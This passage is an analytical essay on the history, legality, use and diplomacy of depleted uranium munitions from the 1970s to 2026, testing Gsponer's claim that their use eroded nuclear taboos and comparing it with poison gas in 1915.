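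The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB E Development of DU Munitions* gives an ordinary technical history of that choice. Through the 1960s the Army preferred tungsten, because manufacturers could not make uranium alloys consistently and tests against older Soviet tanks showed no clear advantage. By the mid-1970s the newest armour seemed likely to stop tungsten carbide, Air Force and Navy tests in smaller guns had favoured uranium, and a new uranium alloy with a little titanium could withstand being fired from a tank gun. The department has an interest in defending its decision, but *The Emergence and Decline of the Debate over Depleted Uranium Munitions* (Fahey, 2004), which criticises the government for failing to assess DU honestly, gives much the same explanation and adds the high cost of tungsten alloy.

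Gsponer responds to the cost argument that DU is cheap only as a raw material, and that safe handling and cleanup make it more expensive than tungsten over its whole life. That may be true, but buyers often look at the purchase price, and a shortage can leave them little choice. Citing the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Gsponer notes in the same paper that Germany apparently put uranium in ammunition after 1943 because it was short of tungsten, which would explain this use without a radiological motive.

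The US Navy's choice of ammunition is further evidence against the idea that a "nuclear lobby" was pushing radioactive materials into general use. The Navy had chosen DU for the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, but went back to tungsten in 1989, two years before the Gulf War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, tests had shown that tungsten was good enough and would reduce the chance of radiation exposure. The Navy gave up little by switching, because missiles are much softer targets than tanks, but it did treat the radioactivity as a drawback.

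Gsponer considers six military reasons for using DU in Iraq: its effectiveness, its tendency to burn, the chance to test it in battle, the fear it inspires, the resemblance of its radiological effects to those of future nuclear weapons, and its price. Some facts support the testing motive. Britain hurriedly adapted ammunition developed for its new Challenger 2 tank so that the older Challenger 1 could fire it in the war, and the round could then be labelled "combat proven". Gsponer admits that there is no direct evidence that anyone considered the fear or the resemblance to nuclear weapons.

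The paper's conclusion nevertheless calls it "certain" that officials had investigated the consequences, and says that one "must admit" they took the increased likelihood of nuclear use into account. Part of the indirect evidence is that published documents do not discuss the long-term radioactivity of future nuclear weapons. This evidence is weak, because the documents would look the same if their writers had never connected the two subjects.

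Officials did foresee contamination. Fahey quotes a 1974 American military review warning that inhaled or swallowed DU "may be locally significant" where armies used it widely. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the same review judged the health hazards practically negligible and mainly chemical. The department and its critics still disagree about whether it took the warning seriously enough. But knowing that DU weapons leave toxic and radioactive dust does not show that officials chose them to prepare the public for nuclear war.

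### Why armies did not use radiological weapons before 1991

The second step requires an existing taboo, and non-use alone cannot establish one. DU also came later than other weapons that spread radioactive material. The obvious comparison is with radiological weapons, which scatter such material to harm people without a nuclear explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to develop them.

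The idea of a radiological weapon dates from before the atomic bomb. In May 1941 a US government committee listed three military uses of nuclear fission, and the first was to drop intensely radioactive material on enemy territory. The same month, a science-fiction magazine published a story by Robert Heinlein about a similar weapon. *Death Dust*, by the proliferation researchers Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and later Iraq produced and tested radiological weapons, but that no state used them in war or made them part of its arsenal.

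Meyer, Bidgood and Potter give practical reasons for this. The weapons were difficult to make and maintain, they came to look less useful than chemical or nuclear weapons, and neither side worried much about the other's programme. The American programme had settled on the isotope tantalum-182 but had no dedicated facilities for producing it, because plutonium for bombs took priority. Poor intelligence about the Soviet effort also made the work seem less urgent. The Soviet programme had senior supporters, which the American one never did, but they were gone by 1958 and the programme then faded. The Luxembourg Forum's *It’s time to prohibit radiological weapons* adds that the decision to stop was "by no means preordained".

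None of these reasons was that radiological weapons were wrong. A norm may have formed later, when the weapons were no longer a realistic option and diplomats began trying to ban them. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter told Kaplan that they want to strengthen the norm against using radiological weapons, so they evidently think one exists. But the figure of 46 years is the time between Hiroshima and the Gulf War, not the length of time anyone had believed the weapons were wrong. For roughly the first third of that period, the two strongest military powers were working on weapons designed to spread radioactivity. The nuclear taboo did not exist from the start either, since by Tannenwald's account it became firmly established only after 1962.

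### How the texts defined the category

Even if there was a norm against radiological weapons by 1991, it might not have covered DU. The oldest relevant text is a 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction from the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments. Zaleski (2011), in *New types and systems of WMD*, points out that this was an odd source. The commission was defining what lay outside its own responsibilities. Its list included atomic explosives, "radioactive material weapons", lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects.

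The phrase "radioactive material weapons" could literally include a uranium shell, but the rest of the definition makes this reading difficult. The definition covers weapons of mass destruction and adds new weapons according to their destructive effect, and a DU round destroys one tank. The definition also did not prohibit any weapons, because it was written to divide work between committees.

In March 1978 Senator Bob Dole spoke in Congress against the Pentagon's plan to make bullets from depleted uranium. As Gsponer quotes the speech, Dole called the plan "shocking" and said it showed a complete lack of sensitivity to the general fear of radioactive materials. Dole also complained that only a strange set of policies could have made uranium cheap enough for bullets.

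Gsponer cites the speech as evidence that the significance of radioactive ammunition was obvious before anyone fired it. At least one prominent politician did see it that way, but by Gsponer's own account the speech was the only parliamentary objection. If there had been a real taboo, a plan to shoot uranium at people would have met more resistance, or nobody would have proposed it. Dole appealed to a widespread fear and, in the passage quoted, mentioned no rule that the plan would break.

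In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft treaty banning radiological weapons, which their delegates explained in speeches recorded in the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979). The draft defined a radiological weapon as a device specifically designed to spread radioactive material in order to cause destruction, damage or injury "by means of the radiation produced by decay". The definition also covered radioactive material designed for such use. The American delegate gave the example of spreading spent reactor fuel over land to make it impassable, or over a town to kill people or force them to leave.

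A DU round meets neither part of this definition. Its makers did not design it to spread uranium, although it does so when it burns, and it destroys a tank by the force of the impact. The draft also banned the intentional spreading of radioactive material that did not count as a radiological weapon, but the condition that radiation must cause the harm probably applied there too. The American delegate, A. S. Fisher, left out that condition when he summarised this part in one sentence as a "broad prohibition" on spreading such material to cause destruction, damage or injury. However, a draft resolution before the UN General Assembly (1979) described the danger that the treaty would prevent as injury from radiation.

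Fisher said the definition had been a major challenge because radioactive materials have so many uses that do not involve harming anyone with radiation. Both delegates then put nearly identical statements on record that the treaty would restrict only the uses it expressly banned. Neither mentioned DU, although both countries had reasons to protect it. The United States had sent aircraft armed with DU to Europe the year before, and Fahey cites reports that the Soviet Union had deployed an air-launched missile containing uranium in 1975. The speeches do not show whether the negotiators excluded DU deliberately or did not think of it as a radiological weapon.

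In 1980 Congress explicitly exempted some DU exports from nuclear law. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Exportation of uranium depleted in the isotope 235* (1980), covers DU used in military equipment "solely" for its density or its tendency to burn, characteristics "unrelated to its radioactivity". These exports are exempt from the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act as long as the ordinary controls on arms or other exports cover them. The exemption is still in use, and under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the officials who license other arms exports also handle DU in weapons.

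The law covers exports, not whether an army may fire the ammunition. It supports Gsponer's argument in one respect, because DU needed an exemption and tungsten does not. Gsponer also objects that no one can prove that a buyer wants uranium solely for its density. But for tank ammunition, a simple test is whether the weapon would work without its radioactivity. A DU round would, unlike a bomb full of reactor waste.

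Diplomats outside the two superpowers also seem not to have counted DU munitions as radiological weapons. The United Nations (1985) wrote that radiological weapons were "not known to exist at present", although American forces had by then held DU ammunition for about seven years. The joint draft never became a treaty.

### A broken taboo, or a category that left DU out

One reading of this history, Gsponer's, is that the norm concerned radioactivity itself. The wording of treaties and export laws then doesn't matter, because legal drafting can't remove a shared expectation. The best evidence for this reading is the reaction after 1991, when many people who had paid no attention to DU in storage were alarmed that armies had fired it. Gsponer calls this common sense, and says that uranium is different in kind from tungsten or steel, however weak its radiation. The two governments that did most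 to define radiological weapons were also interested parties, so their definitions are poor evidence of what everyone else believed.

On the other reading, governments had defined forbidden weapons more than ten years before the war, so that DU was not one of them. They defined such a weapon by the harm it was meant to do, and the harm from a DU round's radiation was incidental. Some governments had earlier treated tear gas similarly, as an exception to the ban on chemical weapons.

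The second reading fits the behaviour of officials better. They tested DU for about twenty years, commissioned reviews of its hazards, debated its price and passed a law allowing its export, which is not how people treat a taboo act. The first reading may still describe the feelings of much of the public, but a fear of radioactive materials is weaker than a shared belief that nobody may ever use them in battle.

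Gsponer could still be partly right under the second reading. If there was a norm against all military use of radioactive materials, the exemptions narrowed it on paper between 1978 and 1980, and the use of depleted uranium in the Gulf War only followed the narrower version. The norm would then have eroded before the first use and made that use possible. Anyone looking for the effect of a precedent should therefore be careful about treating 1991 as the beginning.

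### The dispute over lawfulness

No treaty bans DU ammunition. Its opponents rely on general rules of war, including the bans on poison, on weapons whose effects cannot be confined to military targets, and on severe and lasting damage to the environment. They argue that uranium dust remains after the battle and can harm civilians.

Charli Carpenter considered these arguments in Duck of Minerva's *Depleted Uranium Munitions* (2009) and concluded that using DU was probably lawful, because nobody had conclusively shown the effects that would make it unlawful. Most governments and the leading humanitarian organisations had not called it a violation. The International Committee of the Red Cross had said in 2001 that uranium levels rose only marginally where armies had fired DU, except at the points of impact. Better evidence of widespread harm to civilians would weaken this legal position even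 without a new treaty.

Governments that use DU have also defended it by pointing to its purpose. In a 2001 letter that Gsponer quotes, the British defence minister Lewis Moonie wrote that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are indiscriminate and designed to kill or incapacitate large numbers of people, and that DU ammunition is not. Gsponer agrees but says this ignores the radioactivity. Moonie's argument also answers only part of the legal case, since a weapon designed for a lawful purpose can still have unlawful effects.

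Carpenter was more interested in why Israel had denied accusations that it used DU in Gaza, when apparently no law prohibited its use. Duck of Minerva raises the possibility that a norm against DU was emerging without a treaty. If so, the norm gained strength after the first use, which is the opposite of what the erosion argument would predict.

### From depleted uranium to fusion weapons

The third step, that leaders and the public accepted DU, is only partly right. Gsponer says that most political leaders and opinion-formers did not object, but also describes an immediate public reaction and many thousands of activists campaigning for a ban. Governments later became more cautious. The WISE Uranium Project, which campaigns on uranium issues, reports that 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on DU that drew on calls for a precautionary approach, while four (the United States,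 Britain, France and Israel) voted against it and 27 abstained. Supporting the resolution did not amount to condemning DU, but it is hard to describe as acceptance.

Gsponer sees the use of depleted uranium as a precedent for "fourth-generation" nuclear weapons. These hypothetical warheads would get nearly all their energy from nuclear fusion, without the plutonium or enriched uranium that existing bombs need. Each would explode with the force of 1 to 100 tons of TNT, far more than an ordinary missile warhead but far less than existing nuclear weapons, which yield thousands or millions of tons. Because they would be small and leave little fallout, commanders might find more occasions to use them. Gsponer also argues that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would not stop their development, because in practice governments interpret its ban on nuclear explosions as covering only those with a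 fission chain reaction.

The link with DU comes from a calculation that Gsponer published with two colleagues in 2002. According to Gsponer, firing one ton of DU has about the same long-term radiological effect as using 100 to 1,000 guided weapons with pure-fusion warheads of 1 to 10 tons each. At that rate, the roughly 400 tons of DU fired in Iraq would correspond to at least 40,000 such warheads. A government that wanted to use a few of these warheads could say that they would leave less radioactivity than ammunition the world had already tolerated.

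The calculation covers only the radioactivity left behind. Gsponer acknowledges that a fusion warhead would release an intense burst of radiation when it exploded, which a DU round does not. If both leave little radioactivity behind, as the calculation implies, advocates of fusion weapons could defend them on that ground without mentioning DU.

They would also have to persuade people that fallout is the main objection to nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's bright line depends on whether a weapon is nuclear, however small it is. Supporters of the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, had already made a similar argument in the 1980s, promising that it could stop a Soviet tank invasion without destroying the surrounding towns. According to Gsponer, its opponents won the debate, and armies never deployed such warheads in large numbers because nobody found a convincing use for them.

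DU is even less useful as a legal precedent, because a lawyer could accept every argument for it and still reject a fusion warhead. The usual defence of DU is that its radioactivity has nothing to do with how it works. That defence doesn't apply to a fusion warhead, whose explosion is a nuclear reaction. Both delegates also told the Committee on Disarmament that the joint draft of 1979 did not cover nuclear explosives, which they treated as a separate category.

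A better version of this step is that governments may have learned from DU that they can avoid breaking a rule by narrowing what it covers, which could have made them readier to do it again. DU did not count as a radiological weapon because governments defined those weapons by their purpose, and a fusion warhead might not count as a nuclear explosive because they interpret "nuclear explosion" as fission. Gsponer does not show that any government drew this lesson, and they hardly needed DU to learn it, given the earlier example of tear gas.

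### The prediction about nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in the thirty-five years since the Gulf War. This tells against Gsponer's final step less than it might seem to, because the claim is only that nuclear use became more probable. If the chance of nuclear use in any year is *p*, and is the same and independent each year, the chance of getting through thirty-five years without it is

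(1 − *p*)³⁵

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk *p* would have been 0.5 per cent without DU. The chance of no nuclear use would then have been 84 per cent. If DU had doubled the annual risk to 1 per cent, the chance would still have been 70 per cent. No nuclear use is only about 1.2 times as likely if DU had no effect as if it doubled the risk, so the record is almost no evidence against a small effect. If DU had raised the annual risk to 10 per cent, the chance of no nuclear use would have been under 3 per cent, so the record is good evidence against a very large effect.

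A nuclear attack during those years would not have proved the prediction either, unless the example of DU had influenced the government responsible. Many other things affected the risk, including the end of the Cold War and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter told Kaplan that Russia had shown renewed interest in nuclear weapons that would spread as much contamination as possible. This is the recent development that most worries them, but it does not resemble the one Gsponer expected, and they did not connect it with DU.

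The prediction also depends on fusion warheads, which no state is known to have built. If none exist, a precedent could not have led to their use. Better evidence would be a government developing one and defending it by comparing its radioactivity with DU's.

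## The record of depleted uranium since 1991

It is hard to test whether DU has made nuclear war more likely, but easier to trace what governments did with DU itself. The United States fired it in four more conflicts after 1991. Britain is the only other state confirmed to have fired it at all. Opposition was weak during the Gulf War and grew over the next twenty years.

### How much DU armies have fired

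American forces fired nearly all the DU of the 1991 war. The total was about 290 tonnes, which some accounts give as 320 because they use American short tons of 907 kilograms. Aircraft fired about 850,000 rounds containing between 0.15 and 0.3 kilograms of uranium each, or roughly 245 tonnes. Tanks fired just under 10,000 much larger rounds, which held about 45 tonnes. British tanks added fewer than 100 rounds, or less than a tonne. Gsponer's comparison with fusion warheads used roughly 400 tons for Iraq, which is too high for 1991 alone but would fit the wars of 1991 and 2003 together.

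Aircraft therefore fired more than four-fifths of the DU. Gsponer's estimate of a 10 per cent advantage over tungsten covers only the long rods that tanks fire, so it does not apply to most of the DU used in the war.

| Conflict | Who fired DU | Rounds | Approximate amount of DU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | United States, Britain | about 860,000 | 290 tonnes |
| Bosnia, 1994–95 | United States | about 10,800 | 3 tonnes |
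| Kosovo war, 1999 | United States | about 31,000 | 9 tonnes |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States, Britain | hundreds of thousands | 100 to 200 tonnes |
| Syria, 2015 | United States | 5,265 | 1.6 tonnes |

American A-10 ground-attack aircraft flying under NATO command fired the depleted uranium rounds used in Bosnia and Kosovo. NATO did not give the United Nations a total for Kosovo until early 2000, after the bombing had ended. The figure for Iraq in 2003 is the least certain, because the United States never published a full account. Britain said it fired 1.9 tonnes there.

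The targets also changed. Pentagon guidelines dating back at least to a 1975 Air Force review reserved DU for tanks and other armoured vehicles. But according to *US promised it wouldn’t use Depleted Uranium in Syria* (2017) by Airwars, a group that monitors air strikes and civilian harm, firing records from the 2003 invasion show that most DU rounds were fired at "soft" targets such as unarmoured vehicles and troop positions. Airwars adds that American forces fired many of the rounds in densely populated areas.

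### The promise not to use DU in Syria

In March 2015 the American-led coalition fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria publicly ruled out using DU. The coalition's spokesman, John Moore, said that its aircraft "have not been and will not be using" DU in either country. Later that month a Pentagon representative said that the A-10s would not have access to the ammunition, because Islamic State did not have the tanks it was designed to penetrate.

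Eight months later, American A-10s fired DU at lines of oil trucks in the Syrian desert. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, eventually told Airwars that the aircraft had fired 1,490 DU rounds on 16 November and 3,775 on 22 November, mixed with a smaller number of explosive rounds. The attacks destroyed about 350 vehicles. The trucks had no armour, and American officials believed that most of the drivers were civilians. Before the first attack, aircraft dropped leaflets warning the drivers to leave.

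A spokesman said that the crews had used DU because it gave a "higher probability of destruction for targets". Doug Weir, then head of the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW), replied that the explosive rounds would probably have been enough against tankers. The spokesman's reason is also much broader than the one the Pentagon had given in March, because it would justify using DU against almost any target.

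The coalition released videos of the attacks without mentioning the ammunition. In October 2016, a journalist first reported the use of DU. Central Command and the Air Force initially denied it, then gave differing accounts, and confirmed the dates and numbers only in early 2017. Poor record-keeping, rather than a cover-up, may explain the confusion. But the original promise suggests that officials expected DU to cause them political trouble, since they had no reason to make such a promise about ordinary bullets. The coalition needed Iraq's cooperation, and Iraq's government had told the United Nations in 2014 of its "deep concern" about the harm from DU.

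The expected penalty was therefore above zero, but too low to ensure that the promise was kept. When the facts came out, campaigners criticised the United States, but no government punished it. Another air force considering DU could reasonably have concluded that it would face little more than bad publicity.

### Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Britain announced in March 2023 that it would send DU rounds to Ukraine with its Challenger 2 tanks, and confirmed the next month that it had sent them. In September the United States promised DU rounds for the Abrams tanks it was supplying. Both tanks already used this ammunition, so the decision to send it followed largely from the choice of tank.

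Russia objected loudly, though it has DU tank rounds of its own. Eslami, Vieira and Al-Marashi (2024), in *Depleted uranium munitions and the Ukraine war*, recount that President Vladimir Putin said Russia would be forced to react, and that Russian officials accused the West of sending weapons with a "nuclear component". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Britain was "ready to violate international humanitarian law", as he said it had in Yugoslavia in 1999. The American spokesman John Kirby replied that if Russia was worried about its tanks and their crews, it could take them home.

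Within days of the British announcement, Putin said that Russia would station short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. Eslami and colleagues treat this as a response to the DU shipment. Putin's announcement is the closest any government has come to linking DU with nuclear weapons in practice, but the shipment may have been more the occasion for it than the cause. Putin also said that Belarus had long been asking for such weapons, and the precedent he cited was the United States' decades of keeping nuclear weapons on its allies' territory, rather than the use of DU in 1991.

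No one has established that either army has fired DU in Ukraine. Eslami and colleagues contradict themselves, writing that both sides have used it, citing ICBUW, but later describing thousands of tanks destroyed without DU and Ukraine as only "potentially considering" its use. It would not be surprising if Ukrainian crews had fired some of the rounds, since they received them to fight Russian tanks, but delivery alone is not enough evidence to count Ukraine as a new user.

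DU use in the 2026 war with Iran is not established either. American A-10s were in the region, and Iranian strikes damaged one at a base in Jordan that September (Ali, 2026, *Iran attack on base in Jordan damaged American military aircraft*). An A-10 can fly with or without DU rounds, so its presence shows only that the United States could have used them. The lack of a confirmed report is only weak evidence that it did not, because the first report that the attacks in Syria had involved DU came eleven months after them.

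### Why more countries could own DU without any changing its mind

The U.S. Department of Defense has said that DU is spreading to other countries' arsenals. Gsponer found that no country that had decided against DU penetrators changed its policy after the Gulf War. The two statements are compatible because they are about different countries.

The number of countries that own DU ammunition can grow even if no country that rejected it changes its mind. Suppose that in 1991 ten countries had DU rounds, ten had considered them and chosen tungsten, and thirty had never decided. If six of the thirty then bought DU rounds, the number of owners would rise to sixteen. These numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Germany developed tungsten rounds for its Leopard 2 tanks and kept using them. A country that bought its tanks from a DU producer could get the ammunition from the same supplier,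 and American law had made such exports easier since 1980.

Countries that had rejected DU are better evidence of the precedent's effect than countries that had no policy. They had already weighed its advantages against the objections, so a change of policy after 1991 would have suggested that the war had changed their judgment. A country without a policy may have just taken the ammunition that came with its tanks. DU had also begun to spread before the 1991 war, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all developed DU ammunition during the Cold War.

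The Pentagon's statement may well be accurate, but it concerns ownership. After thirty-five years, the only confirmed users of DU are still the two countries that fired it in 1991, although others already had it then or have acquired it since. Eslami and colleagues mention unconfirmed reports that Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006. Many of the other countries with DU have fought no large tank battles since the Gulf War, so this record is as consistent with a lack of occasion to use it as with restraint.

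### A backlash that arrived late

Most governments tolerated depleted uranium (DU) in the early 1990s, and the Kosovo war was the turning point. In 2001, when European soldiers who had served in the Balkans worried about their health, the European Parliament called for a moratorium on DU. That year Iraq proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on the effects of DU, but Eslami and colleagues note that it failed to win a majority. Campaigners founded the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW) in October 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq.

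In 2007 Indonesia proposed a resolution on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, and this one passed easily. It mentioned the "potential harmful effects" of DU and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Moves to Decrease Operational Readiness of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, only the Czech Republic, Israel, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States voted against it. Iraq's isolation under Saddam Hussein may partly explain the different result in 2001, because many governments would have been reluctant to support anything Iraq proposed.

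The UN General Assembly has returned to the subject regularly since then. The official record of its first vote is *Effects of the use of armaments and ammunitions containing depleted uranium* (2007), and later resolutions have the same title. The 2008 count comes from the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *141 states support second uranium weapons resolution in UN General Assembly vote*. The share in favour is a percentage of all states that voted yes, voted no or abstained.

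| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 136 | 5 | 36 | 77% | UN General Assembly |
| 2008 | 141 | 4 | 34 | 79% | Campaign Against Depleted Uranium |
| 2010 | 148 | 4 | 30 | 81% | UN General Assembly |
| 2012 | 155 | 4 | 27 | 83% | UN General Assembly |
| 2014 | 150 | 4 | 27 | 83% | UN General Assembly |
| 2016 | 151 | 4 | 28 | 83% | UN General Assembly |
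| 2018 | 151 | 4 | 25 | 84% | UN General Assembly |
| 2020 | 159 | 3 | 24 | 85% | UN General Assembly |
| 2022 | 147 | 5 | 23 | 84% | UN General Assembly |
| 2024 | 152 | 4 | 30 | 82% | UN General Assembly |
| 2026 | Vote due late in the year | | | | |

The next vote in the Assembly's two-year cycle falls in late 2026. The First Committee, which considers disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does, was already voting on other texts on 2 November, as The New Indian Express reported in *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026).

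*UN General Assembly votes on uranium weapons with a large majority* (2021), by the campaign group ICBUW, describes the resolution as more of a procedural one, which neither bans DU nor starts treaty negotiations. In the 2024 text, summarised in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Assembly invited states that had fired DU to tell affected countries, on request, where and how much they had fired. It also encouraged help with contaminated sites and asked for more research. A government can support all of these measures and still regard DU as a lawful weapon.

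Voting yes also requires very little of a government, so a backlash can last for decades without being intense. Only six governments sent statements for the Secretary-General's 2024 report on the subject, according to ICBUW's *Again great majority of UN Member States (152/4/30) in favor* (2025). Qatar proposed an international group to look into controlling DU, and Mexico wanted legally binding standards. Serbia described contamination from the 1999 bombing and asked for more research and medical monitoring.

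Some governments changed their position in the critics' favour. The Netherlands was one of five states that opposed the 2007 resolution, but it had switched to voting yes by 2024. Belgium, Italy, Greece and Norway also voted yes that year, although they are military allies of the two countries that have fired DU. The United States, Britain, France and Israel voted no in both 2008 and 2024, so the main users have not accepted even this mild text.

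### National bans and the missing treaty

Belgium became the first country to ban DU weapons. Its parliament heard scientific experts disagree about the risk, then passed a law in May 2007 covering ammunition and armour plating made with depleted or other industrial uranium. The law took effect in June 2009. Costa Rica followed in 2011, but it had abolished its army in the 1940s, so its ban gave up no military capability. Belgium's ban is stronger evidence because Belgium has armed forces and hosts NATO's headquarters.

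Campaigners want a worldwide treaty banning depleted uranium weapons, but only two countries have banned them in thirty-five years. ICBUW has written a draft convention, and the European Parliament called for a treaty in 2008, but governments have not begun negotiations.

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had examined the legality of DU in 2009, later studied why some weapons attract major humanitarian campaigns and others do not. She argues that an issue raised by smaller groups rarely gets far unless it is adopted by an organisation at the centre of the field, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross or Human Rights Watch. Governments, donors and other campaigners look to these central organisations to decide which causes are serious. When choosing issues, the organisations consider how much harm a weapon does, whether it fits their mandate, who is already working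 on it, and how taking it up would affect their relations with other groups.

DU did badly by these standards. The evidence of harm was disputed, and the issue fell between arms control, public health and the environment, so no leading organisation was clearly responsible for it. If Carpenter is right, DU has no treaty partly because a few influential organisations, with limited staff and reputations to protect, campaigned against other weapons instead. The lack of a treaty therefore does not show that the world accepted the case for DU. This explanation is hard to separate from the simpler one that DU is less harmful than the weapons they chose, because they chose partly by judging harm.

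The health evidence supports concern about particular groups more than a claim of widespread illness. The IAEA's calculations suggest significant doses for people who enter a vehicle soon after a DU round hits it, and very small ones for most residents. American doctors have followed about 80 veterans of the 1991 war who were in or on vehicles hit by DU in friendly fire. Decades later, those who still carry fragments excrete unusually large amounts of uranium, but the doctors have found no clear kidney disease or pattern of cancers. A group of 80 is too small to rule out a rise in a rare disease. If 1 per cent of such men would develop a particular cancer anyway, doubling the risk would raise the expected number of cases from 0.8 to 1.6. Doctors in Iraq have reported more cancers and birth defects in areas of heavy fighting, but they usually didn't know how much uranium each patient had absorbed,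 and the wars exposed people to many other hazards. Airwars reports that most scientists and doctors see very little direct epidemiological evidence linking DU to illness, because nobody has done the large studies that could settle the question. Fear of DU also causes distress and anxiety, whether or not the uranium does physical harm.

### Is Ukraine making DU normal again?

Eslami and colleagues argue that the war in Ukraine could reverse the stigma that built up after 2001. They warn of a "DU renaissance" in which governments come to see the ammunition as normal and acceptable. In their view, countries that have used DU will feel vindicated, those that own it will see less reason to get rid of it, and others will consider making it. They name Poland and Iran as possible new producers.

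Part of this claim about precedent is plausible. When Britain and the United States supplied DU to a country defending itself against invasion, they gave the ammunition a more sympathetic user than it had ever had. Ukraine's statement for the 2024 UN report went further than asking for an exception. According to ICBUW, it urged governments to be critical of Russia's claims about the "alleged" risks of DU, which it called part of a disinformation campaign. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction applies here. A government that says DU is dangerous but necessary in an emergency leaves the objection in place, while one that doubts the danger attacks the reason for the objection.

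The voting evidence is weaker than it first appears. Eslami and colleagues point to the fall in support at the UN from 159 votes in 2020 to 147 in 2022. Most of that fall occurred because eleven fewer states took part in 2022, and the share in favour dropped only from 85 to 84 per cent. The Assembly also held the 2022 vote in December, three months before Britain announced that it would send DU to Ukraine, so the shipment did not cause the change.

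The 2024 vote is better evidence, because it came after the shipments. Votes in favour rose to 152, but abstentions rose faster, from 23 to 30, and the share in favour fell to its lowest since 2010. (ICBUW announced a rise "from 143 to 152", but 143 was the First Committee's count a few weeks earlier.) Finland, Iceland, New Zealand and Sweden voted yes in 2022 but abstained in 2024. If they had voted yes again, the share would have been 84 per cent, the same as in 2022.

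ICBUW suggests that new NATO membership or a mistaken view of the war in Ukraine may explain these changes. Membership could explain Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2023 and 2024, but not Iceland, a founding member, or New Zealand, which is not in NATO. Support for Ukraine could explain all four. They may have concluded that DU is acceptable, or they may only have wanted to avoid embarrassing Ukraine and its suppliers during the war. If they return to voting yes after the war, the wish to avoid embarrassment will seem the more likely reason.

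Russia's behaviour also mixed principle with convenience. It had accused Britain of sending weapons with a nuclear component, but in 2024 it abstained on a resolution about the dangers of DU. Ukraine abstained as well. Both governments apparently judged DU mainly by who was using it and against whom.

The evidence about new producers is also weak. Poland's prime minister said in April 2023 that the country was considering making its own DU rounds, but Poland had ordered Abrams tanks the year before, so it already had a reason to want ammunition for them. For Iran, Eslami and colleagues rely largely on its development of a tank that could fire DU rounds, which doesn't show that Iran has decided to make them. They also worry that acceptance of DU could encourage the use of landmines and cluster munitions, but by their own account armies had been using both in Ukraine since 2022, before any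 DU shipment.

The war has probably weakened the objection to DU among some of Ukraine's supporters. There is little sign yet of a wider revival of DU weapons. A confirmed decision by a new country to make or fire them would be much stronger evidence of one than speeches and abstentions.

### DU under the four tests

The United States, the first user, has fired DU in five conflicts over twenty-four years, and Britain has fired it in two. The amounts rose and fell with the size of each war rather than growing steadily, but American forces came to use DU more freely, firing it at trucks and troops as well as armour. The first use in 1991 may not have caused any of this, because the United States already owned the ammunition and would probably have fired it in its next large war anyway.

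The case for erosion is weakest on adoption by other countries, if adoption means use. More countries own DU now than in 1991, but only the first two users are confirmed to have fired it. Ukraine could change this by becoming the first new user in more than thirty years. It would have got the ammunition from the original users, which is a more direct route to adoption than following their example.

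Some governments have accepted the justification and others have not. Most have not called DU illegal, and those that fire it still describe it as conventional. But around four-fifths of states that take part in the UN votes support precaution, Belgium and Costa Rica have banned it, and in 2015 American officials found it useful to promise not to use it. DU had few organised opponents in 1991, so acceptance has fallen since the first use, though it may have partly recovered since 2022.

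There is no sign that any government has used DU to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary, although Gsponer feared this would happen. Russia did nearly the opposite in 2023, when it made DU seem nuclear to condemn its opponents. That could still be dangerous, because a government could use an opponent's DU shells as an excuse to threaten a nuclear attack. But the excuse works only if people still find radioactive weapons alarming.

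The clearest erosion in this record took place inside the American armed forces and did not depend on other countries using DU. The old guideline reserved DU for armoured targets, but by 2003 American forces were firing most of their DU rounds at other targets. In Syria, the Pentagon first cited the absence of tanks as a reason not to use DU, then used it against oil trucks.

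## What happened after the first use of other weapons

The United States and Britain are still the only confirmed users of DU, thirty-five years after the Gulf War. Armies adopted some other weapons much faster, and British troops used poison gas only five months after Germany did. But nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. The cases below were chosen for their different outcomes, so comparing them may suggest what leads others to follow a first use, but it can't show how often others follow.

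### Poison gas in 1915

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into French trenches. Armies had already tried irritant gases, but nobody had used a lethal one on this scale. Germany had accepted an 1899 declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany's defenders said the declaration did not cover cylinders because they are not projectiles, much as other governments later argued that a uranium shell is not a radiological weapon.

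The British commander, Sir John French, asked London for similar weapons the next day, and his troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September. This is unusually direct evidence of a precedent's effect, because Britain had no such weapon ready and French asked for one in response to the German attack. But he wanted to retaliate against an enemy that was already gassing his men, which is different from deciding that gas had become acceptable. Every army that took up gas over the next three years was fighting in the same war.

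Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War but did not decide its outcome. In 1925 governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not making or keeping them. Italy nevertheless gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas.

### Submarines and the bombing of cities

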